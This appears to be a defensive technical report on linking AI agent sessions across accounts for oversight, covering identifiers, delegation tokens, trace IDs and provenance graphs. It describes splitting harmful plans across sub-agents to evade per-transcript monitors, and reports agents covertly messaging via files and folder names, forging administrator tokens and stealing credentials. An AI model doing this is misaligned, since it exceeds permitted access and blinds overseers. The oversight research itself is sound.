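# Linking distributed actions across many AI agent instances and identities

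## What has to be linked, and why one transcript is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools to read files, execute commands, send messages and call other services. Most systems that monitor agents for misuse examine one transcript at a time. A transcript is the record of what a single agent received, wrote and did. Anyone can get past such a system by dividing a harmful plan so that each transcript contains one ordinary-looking step. Linking distributed actions means deciding which transcripts belong together. Investigators of computer intrusions, fraud and false identities have long done similar work, and much of their method applies here.

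The word "agent" can mean a model, a product, a running program or a user name, so this report needs more precise terms. An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the text available to the model) and its own start and end. A *session* is one continuous stretch of work by an instance, recorded as one transcript. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides up a task and starts *sub-agents*, each of which does one part. Each sub-agent is a separate instance, usually with a fresh context that contains only the information the orchestrator passes on. An *account* is the identity under which a service admits a user or an agent. A *controller* is the person, organisation or agent that directs one or more accounts or instances. A *campaign* is a set of actions in several sessions that serve one plan.

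The controller of several accounts can be an AI model. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Anthropic's model Mythos created several accounts to pressure the developers of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

### An example in four sessions

The following invented case recurs in later sections. A company lets people run agents under separate accounts, and the agents share a folder.

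| Session | Account | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Exports a customer table to the shared folder |
| 2 | B | Reformats that file |
| 3 | C, opened that day | Uploads the result to an address outside the company |
| 4 | D | Reads another file in the folder, for an unrelated task |

Sessions 1 to 3 form a campaign that takes customer data out of the company. Session 4 is unrelated. A reader of any single transcript would have little reason to object, since people export tables and reformat files every day. The upload is the most suspicious step, but companies routinely send files to suppliers, and the transcript of session 3 may not show where the file came from. A reader can see the harm only by tracing the file from the customer table to the outside address.

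An overseer, whoever monitors the agents, can make two kinds of error here. Joining session 4 to the others because it touched the same folder would be a *false merge*, and the user of account D might be investigated or banned as a result. Leaving out session 2 because account B touched neither the customer database nor the outside address would be a *false split*. A stricter rule for joining records reduces false merges but produces more false splits, so reducing both requires better evidence.

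### Plan, controller and responsibility

An overseer has to ask separately whether the actions serve one plan, whether they have one controller, and who is responsible for them. Even if the overseer has correctly joined sessions 1 to 3, accounts A, B and C may not have the same controller. One employee may have opened all three, or several people may have divided the work. The user of account B may have been asked to tidy up a file and done so in good faith. Finding a controller also doesn't settle who is responsible, because the controller may be a contractor acting on instructions, or an agent whose owner never wanted the export.

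Recent cases show that an account can be a poor proxy for whoever controls it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Claude account that a reseller used to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Treating that account as one user would have merged their work. In another case in the same report, the Chinese company Alibaba used large pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models, and some of those accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

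Analysts of computer intrusions use data formats that separate these notions. OASIS's *STIX 2.1* (2021), a standard for exchanging information about threats, has separate objects for a campaign, a threat actor and an identity. It defines a campaign as a set of malicious activities over a period of time against specific targets. Analysts often attribute a campaign to a known actor, but the definition does not require this. The standard also has a "grouping" object for records that share a context while an investigation is still open, so an analyst can link records before naming a culprit.

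Actions by the same actor are easy to confuse with actions toward the same objective. While the standard was still under discussion, a mailing list participant who signed as Gary proposed that a campaign's incidents should point to the same actor "and/or have a shared objective". Under that wording, two unrelated plans by one actor would count as one campaign, and so would a single plan that two actors carried out together.

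Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes between attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person who started it, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his scenario, an attack reaches a US Defense Department computer from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. A man in Greece has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, and the friend complained about the facility that was attacked. Blocking the traffic requires identifying only the machine, an arrest requires identifying the man in Greece, and a diplomatic protest requires some judgment about whether the dinner conversation led to the attack. Lin concludes that the right kind of attribution depends on what the decision-maker wants to do with it.

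From here on, *linking* means deciding that separate records belong to the same campaign or controller. *Attribution* means naming who controlled a linked set of actions, or who is responsible for it, with a stated confidence.

### How a plan comes to be spread out

The simplest setting is one person or organisation with many accounts. Alibaba hid its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts behind home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Accounts in such a pool may all do much the same thing in parallel, so the useful evidence tends to be how the controller registered, paid for and connected them. Bans alone don't work for long. One operator whom Anthropic removed in May 2026 regained access within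 days, and within weeks was working from subscriptions under new identities.

An orchestrator that divides a task among sub-agents creates a different problem, because each session contains different work. The best-known case is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the operators targeted about thirty organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that split each intrusion into technical jobs such as scanning a network, checking credentials or extracting data. Claude sub-agents did these jobs, each of which looked legitimate in isolation.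 The framework tracked the state of the attack and combined results from several sessions. People stepped in for a few decisions, such as approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and choosing which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Anthropic credits the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions. The two descriptions are compatible, because persistence is visible only across a series of sessions, not in a single innocent-looking job. This series was also unusually conspicuous, with thousands of requests at its peak and several operations per second. An operator who spread the same jobs over months would have given the investigators much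 less to notice. Anthropic continued the linking after the first alarm, spending the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

Nine months after that report, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, found the same practice among a much wider range of attackers. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published on 4 August 2026, is based on prompt logs, the files in which coding assistants keep their users' requests. The attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found that splitting risky work across several sessions and files was an effective way around the models' safeguards. The logs come only from attackers careless enough to expose them, so they cannot show how common the practice is. Many of these attackers also got what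 they wanted without any elaborate technique.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes a more organised version, a toolkit called Hephaestus with more than a dozen agent roles, in which no single agent had the full objective. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

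Agents can also begin to cooperate without being asked. In July 2026, test agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. In such cases, the overseer may know from the start who owns every session, because the owner launched them all for some other purpose. The agents form their plan later, through whatever they leave for one another to read. Searching for a hidden person behind the accounts would therefore miss the campaign, so the overseer has to link the sessions through the messages and files that pass between instances.

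### What each party can see

A model provider can hold the prompts and outputs of many customers, along with their registration and payment details, so it is best placed to notice when sessions under apparently unrelated accounts are connected. But it can see only the use of its own models, a limit that Anthropic acknowledged in the espionage case. In a later case, much of the activity fell outside that limit. An app studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude wrote the messages of invented users, a small model from another source suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model made the profile pictures. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible within any single exchange. Some customers also use services with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of requests, and Anthropic found one platform using this arrangement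 for concealment.

The company that deploys agents sees fewer users, but in more depth. It owns the files, can know which employee holds which account, and can log every command that an agent runs. Prompt logs like those Talos studied are stored on the machines that run the coding assistants, so an employer can collect them from its own computers. But the logs may not exist when someone needs them. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that poor logging hampered investigators in 18 percent of the incidents that Cisco's responders handled in one quarter. Those were security incidents in general, and probably few involved agents. Agents add further records that a company may never have thought to keep.

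An outside service sees only the activity that reaches its own systems. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events from many short-lived computing environments (sandboxes). According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these records were enough to reconstruct a timeline and identify which credentials the attacker had touched. They did not show which model had powered the agents.

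Independent investigators depend on the data others give them, unless they get lucky, as Talos did when it found exposed logs. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single agent run, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far more than Hugging Face could see, but OpenAI set the dates in scope, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

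In the four-session example, the company could follow the customer file through the folder if it logs access to files. The model provider could compare the four transcripts if all four agents ran on its models and it kept the transcripts. Whoever runs the outside address would see one upload from one account. An investigator arriving a month later would have whatever the company and the provider had kept and were willing to share.

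### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Brown and colleagues measured how well a monitor catches distributed attacks when it reads one transcript at a time. An orchestrator split hacking exercises from Cybench, a public test set, into narrow jobs that looked like ordinary engineering and gave them to sub-agents. The monitor, a language model, saw one sub-agent's context at a time. The researchers also tested the monitor on an attack that divided its task into steps but carried them all out in one context. At modest false-positive rates, the monitor caught essentially all of the single-context attacks but only 20 percent of the distributed ones. Because both attacks divided the task, the separation of contexts most likely explains the gap. The monitor was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might well catch more, but not when the transcript contains no evidence of the attack's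 purpose.

Results of this kind depend on three quantities. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. The results also depend on what counts as a case. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and compute the false-positive rate over harmless conversations. A campaign can therefore count as caught even if most of its sessions remain unlinked.

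Harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones, and this makes even a good monitor hard to act on. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 belong to harmful campaigns, a base rate of 0.1 percent. Its monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent:

- harmful sessions flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- harmless sessions flagged: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995
- share of flags that are correct: 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8 percent

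A reviewer would open about 57 flagged sessions for each harmful one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent. If the attackers divide their work and recall drops to 20 percent, the monitor finds 20 harmful sessions among the same 4,995 false alarms, so only about one flag in 250 is correct. A more sensitive monitor would catch some of the missed sessions but raise even more false alarms.

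One way around this problem is to combine weak evidence from several sessions, as stateful monitors do by keeping evidence from earlier sessions and other accounts. But linking has its own base-rate problem, because it judges pairs of sessions, and there are far more pairs than sessions. The 100,000 sessions in the calculation form about five billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A rule that wrongly joined one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false merges a day. A rule based on use of the same shared folder would make far more errors, because many unrelated sessions use the same folder, and it would link session 4 as readily as session 2. A record that the file uploaded in session 3 derives from the table exported in session 1 is far stronger evidence, but it exists only if someone arranged to keep it before the sessions began.

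## Giving each agent instance an identity and recording who started it

The easiest way to link sessions is to record the link when they start. If every agent instance gets its own identifier and a log records who or what started it, an overseer can find all the sessions that grew out of one request by searching for a shared value, without comparing five billion pairs of sessions. The method captures only the relationships visible to the launching system, so its usefulness depends on which identifiers the operator assigns and which services check them.

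### What the operator assigns

An agent instance needs an identifier, which names it, and a credential, which lets it prove its right to that name. Any program can write "instance 7" in a request, and the receiving service cannot verify the claim unless the program also presents something that other instances cannot produce, such as a signature made with a private key.

Many deployments skip this step. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own passwords or long-lived API keys with agents. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who obtains the string can use it, so a log entry shows which key was used but not who used it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It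 also recommends short-lived credentials for short-lived agents. For company systems, it points to existing tools such as SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs.

It is less clear how long an identifier should last. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. *AICID* (2026), a scheme for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, gives each system a permanent number linked to a public record of its base model and version, human operator and published works. A reader can use the number to find everything a system has published, but not to tell one run of the system from another. An overseer who wants to link sessions needs a lasting identifier for the configured agent and a new one for each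 instance.

The operator should also assign a session identifier, which can be used to find the transcript, and record the *parent*, meaning the person or instance that started the new one. The parent often differs from the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. When an orchestrator starts a sub-agent, the orchestrator is the parent, but the authority still comes from whoever gave the orchestrator its task. The launching system should write these fields itself, because an agent may report its own origin wrongly. The records may still be incomplete if a coding agent starts another agent from the command line and the launching system doesn't detect the new process.

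### Carrying the delegation chain from agent to agent

A sub-agent's request to a service does not automatically identify whom the sub-agent is working for, so that information, called the delegation chain, has to be sent with the request. Systems usually do this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorization server issues and usually signs a piece of data called a *token*, which the program presents with each request. The named fields in a token are its *claims*.

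*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the service cannot tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, the token names the user in a claim called "sub" (subject) and the agent in a claim called "act" (actor). If that agent passes the work to another agent, the server puts the new agent in the "act" claim and nests the earlier one inside it.

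Suppose that the user of account B asked an assistant agent to tidy up the customer file, and the assistant started a sub-agent for the job. The sub-agent's token for the shared folder would include these claims:

```json
{
  "sub": "user-b",
  "aud": "shared-folder",
  "scope": "read write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "instance-b2",
    "act": { "sub": "instance-b1" }
  }
}
```

Here instance-b2 is the sub-agent making the request, and instance-b1 is the assistant that started it. The "aud" (audience) claim names the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the permitted operations.

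*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes the exchange for a company that puts a single gateway in front of its agents' tools. The agent first obtains a token for the user that is valid only for the agent's own application. It sends this token to the company's sign-on server, which checks it and issues a second token, valid for the gateway, with the agent's name added. Because the server adds the name, the agent cannot choose it. The most common configuration mistake is to expect the first token's audience to be the gateway rather than the agent's application. Each further agent in the chain adds one level of nesting.

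Sources differ on how much a nested chain proves. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* calls it a complete, cryptographically bound trail. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that current standards treat the earlier actors as "informational only", with no cryptographic proof of the path. The server's signature covers the whole token, so nobody can alter the names afterwards. That may be enough inside a company with one trusted sign-on server. But the signature proves only that the last server issued a token with those names in it, so when a chain crosses several organisations, the final service has to trust every server along the way to have copied the earlier names faithfully. In a later draft, from June, Prasad and colleagues define six ways to build such a chain, which differ in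 how much of it each service can see.

The standard does not explicitly address repeated actors, so an agent that exchanges its token twice may appear twice in the chain. Anyone using these chains as evidence can therefore overcount the agents if they rely on the depth of the nesting.

Recording a chain also does not restrict it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token that permits an agent to read documents and send email does not encode a rule against combining the two to send confidential data outside. In the four-session example, account A may have permission to export tables, account B to edit files and account C to upload them. Every step of the theft would then have a valid chain, which would help an investigator afterwards but would not prevent the theft.

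### Trace identifiers

Engineers who run large systems already have a simpler way to follow a request from program to program. W3C's *Trace Context*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a line called "traceparent" that programs add to their web requests. The standard gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two digits are the format version. The long string after them is the trace ID, which stays the same for everything that follows from the original request. The shorter string identifies the *span*, or recorded piece of work, that this request came from. The last two digits are flags, and 01 means the sender may have recorded the trace. As http.dev's *Traceparent* explains, each service reads the incoming line, records its own span and sends an updated line to the next service. This produces a tree of spans under one trace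 ID. If an orchestrator starts a trace and every sub-agent continues it, one search for that ID returns the whole tree.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for recording such traces, builds on this format, according to a guide by the software company OpenObserve. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for what a span should record about an agent. "gen_ai.agent.id" identifies the agent, "gen_ai.conversation.id" identifies the conversation, "gen_ai.operation.name" gives the kind of step, and "gen_ai.tool.name" gives the name of the tool. Without common names, an investigator who combines logs from two products must first work out which fields correspond.

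Trace IDs began as a debugging aid, and they are weak evidence on their own. They carry no signature, so any program can drop, copy or replace them. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find a slow service but not to find one particular sub-agent. An attacker who writes the orchestrator also has no reason to keep trace IDs consistent. For example, the operators of the espionage framework that Anthropic found in 2025 could have sent a new trace ID with every request. Trace IDs are most useful alongside signed tokens, because an overseer can compare the two. If they link a request to different orchestrators, there is either a fault or a forgery.

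### A log record for session 2

With these identifiers in place, the company's record of session 2 could look like this:

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-01 10:42:07 UTC | When did the action happen? |
| Agent | file-formatter, version 14 | Which configured agent was running? |
| Instance | instance-b2 | Which running copy of it acted? |
| Credential | key-b2 | What did the instance present as proof? |
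| Session | session-2 | Which transcript holds the rest of the work? |
| Parent | instance-b1 | Who or what started the instance? |
| Account | B | Under which account did the service admit it? |
| Authority | user-b | On whose behalf did it act? |
| Delegation chain | user-b, instance-b1, instance-b2 | Through whom did the authority pass? |
| Trace ID | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | Which other work came from the same request? |
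| Action | Reformat file | What did the instance do? |
| Files | Read customers.csv, wrote customers-clean.csv | What did it use and produce? |

The record links the sub-agent's work to the assistant and to the user of account B. Whether it also links session 2 to sessions 1 and 3 depends on how they began. If a single orchestrator started all three and passed on its trace ID, that ID would appear in all three records and link the sessions despite their different accounts. If three people each started an agent, or one person did so three times, each session would have its own trace ID, and the file names would be the only sign of a possible connection.

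The "authority" field shows whose permission the agent was using, but does not prove that the person understood the task. Some systems ask the user to approve each new step so that somebody is accountable for it. NIST warns that people who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, and an approval given that way is weak evidence of intent.

### Identifiers that outsiders can check

A company can require all of this from its own agents, but an outside service that receives a request from an unknown agent needs an identifier it can verify. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes such identifiers and recommends limited experiments with them, mainly where AI systems could have a large effect, such as in making payments or contacting real people. Instances without an ID would keep their access, but a payment service could limit how fast they make requests. This protects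 harmless users who have no ID, but it also lets attackers go without one and accept the slower service. Limiting the speed of each account would barely slow a campaign already spread over hundreds of accounts.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs need a cryptographic scheme to prevent forgery, but it leaves open when an ID should lead to information about the user. If the ID changes with every instance and can't be traced to anyone, a service can report one misbehaving agent but cannot find the others under the same controller. If the ID always leads to the user, every service the agent visits can track that user. The issuer could keep the link between ID and user private and disclose it only for an investigation, but outsiders would then depend on the issuer to keep records and be willing to share them.

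In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme that lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. They think much of this can be built on existing mechanisms, such as those that give a calendar application access to a user's calendar. A service could then refuse any request without a valid delegation, so an attacker's agent would need a delegation from a user of some kind.

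Standards bodies are also building on existing tools, but their work is still at an early stage. The February paper by Booth and colleagues outlined a NIST project to link agents to their users and actions to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and still calls the project "planned". NIST (2026) completed one supporting piece in September, when it published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The US government's own agencies do not yet share a unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to Doug Cossa, an official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

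*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing a new protocol. Its authors come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the subject, but it does not make the draft a standard.

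Delegation through several agents remains the weak point. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along the chain verify which person the authority came from. The same month, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, noted that the "act" claim has no consistent form across token types. Later drafts address these gaps, but a company that wants a reliable chain today probably has to issue all the tokens itself.

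### The shared credential at OpenAI

In OpenAI's research environment, each training or evaluation run had its own isolated container. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, many workloads were designed to share one credential for Artifactory, the JFrog package repository that agents used to install software. Yet the environment's controls were partly meant to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

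A credential shared by many agents can't identify which of them took an action. Suppose that 1,000 workloads hold the same credential and one of them writes a file. The repository's log shows that the credential was valid but not which workload used it, so an investigator still has 1,000 candidates instead of the one that separate credentials would leave. The investigator also can't tell from the credential whether two files came from the same agent, and may attribute two agents' work to one agent or one agent's work to two. Revoking the credential to stop one misbehaving workload would also cut off the other 999.

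The agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May 2026. One wrote that it was looking for a file and asked others to upload it. The shared credential already let them write to the repository, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this. On 26 June, agents used the credential to gain administrator access. One used it to obtain a legitimate refresh token, which a program can exchange for a new access token, and submitted this with a forged administrator token. Artifactory accepted the forged token despite its invalid signature and returned a properly signed administrator token.

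OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, nearly eight weeks after the first note. Before then, other records could still narrow down the source of some actions, and on 27 June responders traced a scan of the internal network to a particular evaluation. Separate credentials would not have stopped the agents from communicating, because on 8 July agents started passing messages in folder names. But they would have put an instance's name on each of the early notes, so an overseer could have seen from the repository's log alone that many different runs were writing to one another. After 26 June even those names would have been doubtful, since an administrator can create new users. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made.

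### Where identifiers fail

In the same incident, on 10 July, an agent took 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them where other agents could read them. An investigator who relied only on account names would have suspected those users, who had only left their credentials exposed.

Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an extension of OAuth that NIST recommends, protects against this kind of theft. The client must prove with each request that it holds a particular private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. This protection fails if an intruder controls the machine that holds the key, or if the issuer's own signing key leaks. After such a leak, the name in any token that appears to come from the issuer may be false. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier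 agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to make a new administrator token that Artifactory accepted.

Identifiers also help only in systems that check them. Booth and colleagues restrict their project to agents within enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Services open to the public have less control, and NIST notes that they may struggle to tell an agent from a person when the user has given the agent a password. In the four-session example, whoever runs the outside address may be the person stealing the data, and would have no reason to check the uploading agent's identifier.

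Finally, every delegation chain starts from an account, and a controller can open another one. Account C was new on the day of the upload, and its agent could present a complete, correctly signed chain that leads back to "user-c" without mentioning the users of accounts A and B. Services can make it harder to obtain new accounts in bulk, but a determined controller needs only three for this plan. The company would then hold three such chains with no name in common, and only the customer data would have passed through all three sessions.

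## Tracing actions through files and sub-agents with provenance records

Agents can serve the same plan without exchanging messages. One agent writes a file, comments on a support ticket or saves a note in shared memory, and another reads it hours later. Neither agent needs to appear in the other's transcript. An overseer can still link the sessions if a log records which session wrote the item and which read it. *Provenance* is the recorded history of how a piece of data came about. A *provenance graph* connects these records, so an investigator can follow data from one session to the next.

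### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a standard vocabulary for provenance. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a message. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, so each session is an activity. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a running program, so the user of account B is an agent too.

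| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity | session-2 used customers.csv |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | customers-clean.csv wasGeneratedBy session-2 |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came from changing or building on another | customers-clean.csv wasDerivedFrom customers.csv |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | instance-b2 actedOnBehalfOf instance-b1 |

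Another relation, wasAssociatedWith, connects an activity to the agent responsible for it. W3C defines communication between two activities as one using an entity that the other produced. By this definition, sessions 1 and 2 communicate through the exported file, although their agents never contact each other directly.

Derivation is a stronger claim than use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The act of painting used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, a session may read the customer file and then write an unrelated report. Derivation requires a chain of use and production, but such a chain does not prove derivation, and the standard does not specify what further evidence would.

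### The graph of the four sessions

Suppose the company logs every read and write in the four-session example. Its log might contain these lines, where "upload-1" is the copy that left the company:

```
10:15  session-1            used            customer-table
10:16  customers.csv        wasGeneratedBy  session-1
10:42  session-2            used            customers.csv
10:43  customers-clean.csv  wasGeneratedBy  session-2
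11:05  session-3            used            customers-clean.csv
11:06  upload-1             wasGeneratedBy  session-3
11:20  session-4            used            price-list.pdf
11:21  price-summary.txt    wasGeneratedBy  session-4
```

The first two lines connect the customer table to session 1 and session 1 to customers.csv. The third line also contains customers.csv, so session 2 joins the existing chain. Session 3 joins it through customers-clean.csv. Session 4 shares no entity with the others, so it forms a separate piece of the graph.

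The company can then add the agents from its identity records, which link the three sessions to user-a, user-b and user-c. Only the files connect these branches.

To trace backward, an investigator starts at upload-1 and looks up the activity that produced it, which is session 3. Session 3 used customers-clean.csv, which session 2 had produced from customers.csv. Session 1 had produced customers.csv from the customer table. The investigator has now found all three sessions without comparing account names.

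A forward trace starts at the customer table and collects everything that later depended on it. Here it returns the same three sessions, but in practice it would often return more. If a fifth session had read customers.csv to count customers by region, the forward trace would include that session, which the backward trace would omit because it contributed nothing to the upload. The company could then check whether those counts had also been sent outside the company.

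King and Chen (2005), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, automated the backward trace for Linux computers with a tool called BackTracker. An administrator gives it a suspicious file or process. BackTracker then reads the log from the last event to the first, and adds an object to the graph whenever that object could have affected something already there. It also checks the times, so it would leave out somebody who changed customers.csv at 10:50, because that change could not have affected the file that session 2 finished at 10:43.

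### Folders, files and single notes

The result depends heavily on what the log records as a single entity. Suppose the company had recorded only that a session read from or wrote to the shared folder. The forward trace would then run from the customer table to session 1, then to the folder, and then to session 4, so session 4 would appear to have received customer data. The backward trace from the upload would still omit session 4, because that session only read from the folder. If session 4 had saved its summary there before 11:05, the backward trace would include it too. File-level records contain neither path, so they give no reason to question the user of account D.

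Files can be too coarse as well. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* links an attacker's login sessions when one reads a file that another wrote, and warns that this method creates false dependencies. King and Chen found an example in the command shell, which reads a history file when it starts and adds to it when it exits, so every shell depends on every earlier one. A memory file that all of a company's agents read when they start would have the same effect, as would a ticket database logged as a single object. The company can avoid this by giving each note or ticket comment its own identifier.

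*Agent-Sentry* (2026) goes further and records where each argument of a tool call came from. For the upload in session 3, such a record would show the sources of the file and the outside address separately. If the address came from a web page and the file from the shared folder, an investigator would know to examine the page. However, finer records are harder to collect and can slow a system down.

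BackTracker kept its graphs small partly by ignoring events that give an attacker little control, such as the creation of a new file name in a folder. If it had tracked these events, any program that listed a busy temporary folder would have depended on every program that ever created a file there. King and Chen argued that ignoring them was fairly safe, because existing programs do not generally carry out arbitrary tasks when they see a new file name. Language-model agents can, and the agents in OpenAI's July incident passed messages in folder names. A tracer with BackTracker's original rules could have missed these messages. Logs of agent activity therefore need to include file and folder names and directory listings, despite the extra noise.

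### Dependency explosion

A long-running program reads many inputs and produces many outputs. An ordinary system log records both but not which input led to which output, so an investigator has to assume that each output depends on everything the program had read before. This problem is called *dependency explosion*.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a case in which a user received 14 emails and visited 11 websites in 29 minutes. One email contained a malicious link, and the user's browser downloaded a program that opened a back door. When the researchers traced the program backward, the graph contained 225 connections to the browser, any of which could have been the source. Choosing the connection closest in time would have given the wrong answer, because that one led to Google.

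The first remedy was to filter the graph. In one real attack on a computer that King and Chen had set up as bait, a day's log contained 1,204,166 events. The backward trace reduced these to 9,825, and filtering reduced them to 28. Some of their filters are safe, such as hiding files that nobody changed during the period. Others can remove a link that matters. For example, ignoring the shell's history file removes many false dependencies, but would also hide an attacker who used that file to pass instructions.

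Lee and colleagues instead divided the program's run into smaller units. Most long-running programs repeat a loop that handles one request, click or message at a time, and all 94 programs in their survey did this. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate activity and records when one pass hands work to another. In the browser case, it cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the right email. Across three attack cases, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average, and the programs ran less than 1.4 percent slower. *MPI* later divided runs by the user's task, such as one browser tab or one document, and reported cleaner graphs with less overhead, but MPI requires someone to annotate each program with its task structure.

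Partitioning only partly suits agents. A browser handles most requests independently, but a language model receives its whole context with every call, so a file it read in the morning can affect what it writes in the afternoon. Dividing the session into units would then remove real dependencies. Sub-agents are a more natural boundary because each usually starts with a fresh context, but the orchestrator is still hard to partition because it collects all their results.

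*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) looks for long-running intrusions while they are under way. It searches for events that match known attack steps, such as running a downloaded file or reading a password list, and links them where information flowed from one to the next. It then removes weak connections. For example, an attacker might control a web server that writes to an error log, which an administrator later displays with a separate program. The display program depends on the server, but the attacker would need a second break-in to control that program. HOLMES counts the break-ins each path requires and favors paths that need only one.

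The resulting graphs had 1,875 times fewer edges than the full provenance graphs, and one summarised 10 million log records in 16 nodes. All nine staged attacks scored higher than any harmless activity, although the researchers chose their alarm threshold using the same data. In a later two-week live test, administrators who logged in remotely set off some false alarms.

The preference for short paths makes it harder for an overseer to find a divided plan. If the agents of accounts A, B and C run as separate processes with no common parent, the path from the export to the upload has a count of 3, the highest that Milajerdi and colleagues accepted in their tests. Passing the file through one more account would exceed that limit and break the connection. They also acknowledge that HOLMES may not connect attack steps that begin from separate entry points and exchange no information.

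### Recording prompts, model calls and tool calls

The systems above record programs and files, so an AI agent appears in their graphs like any other long-running process. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's model to what happens inside an agent's session. Each tool call and model call becomes an activity. The prompt, the model's response and the tool's result become entities, and the graph attributes the response to a particular AI agent. Once a programmer marks a tool with a line of code, the software captures that tool's inputs and outputs automatically.

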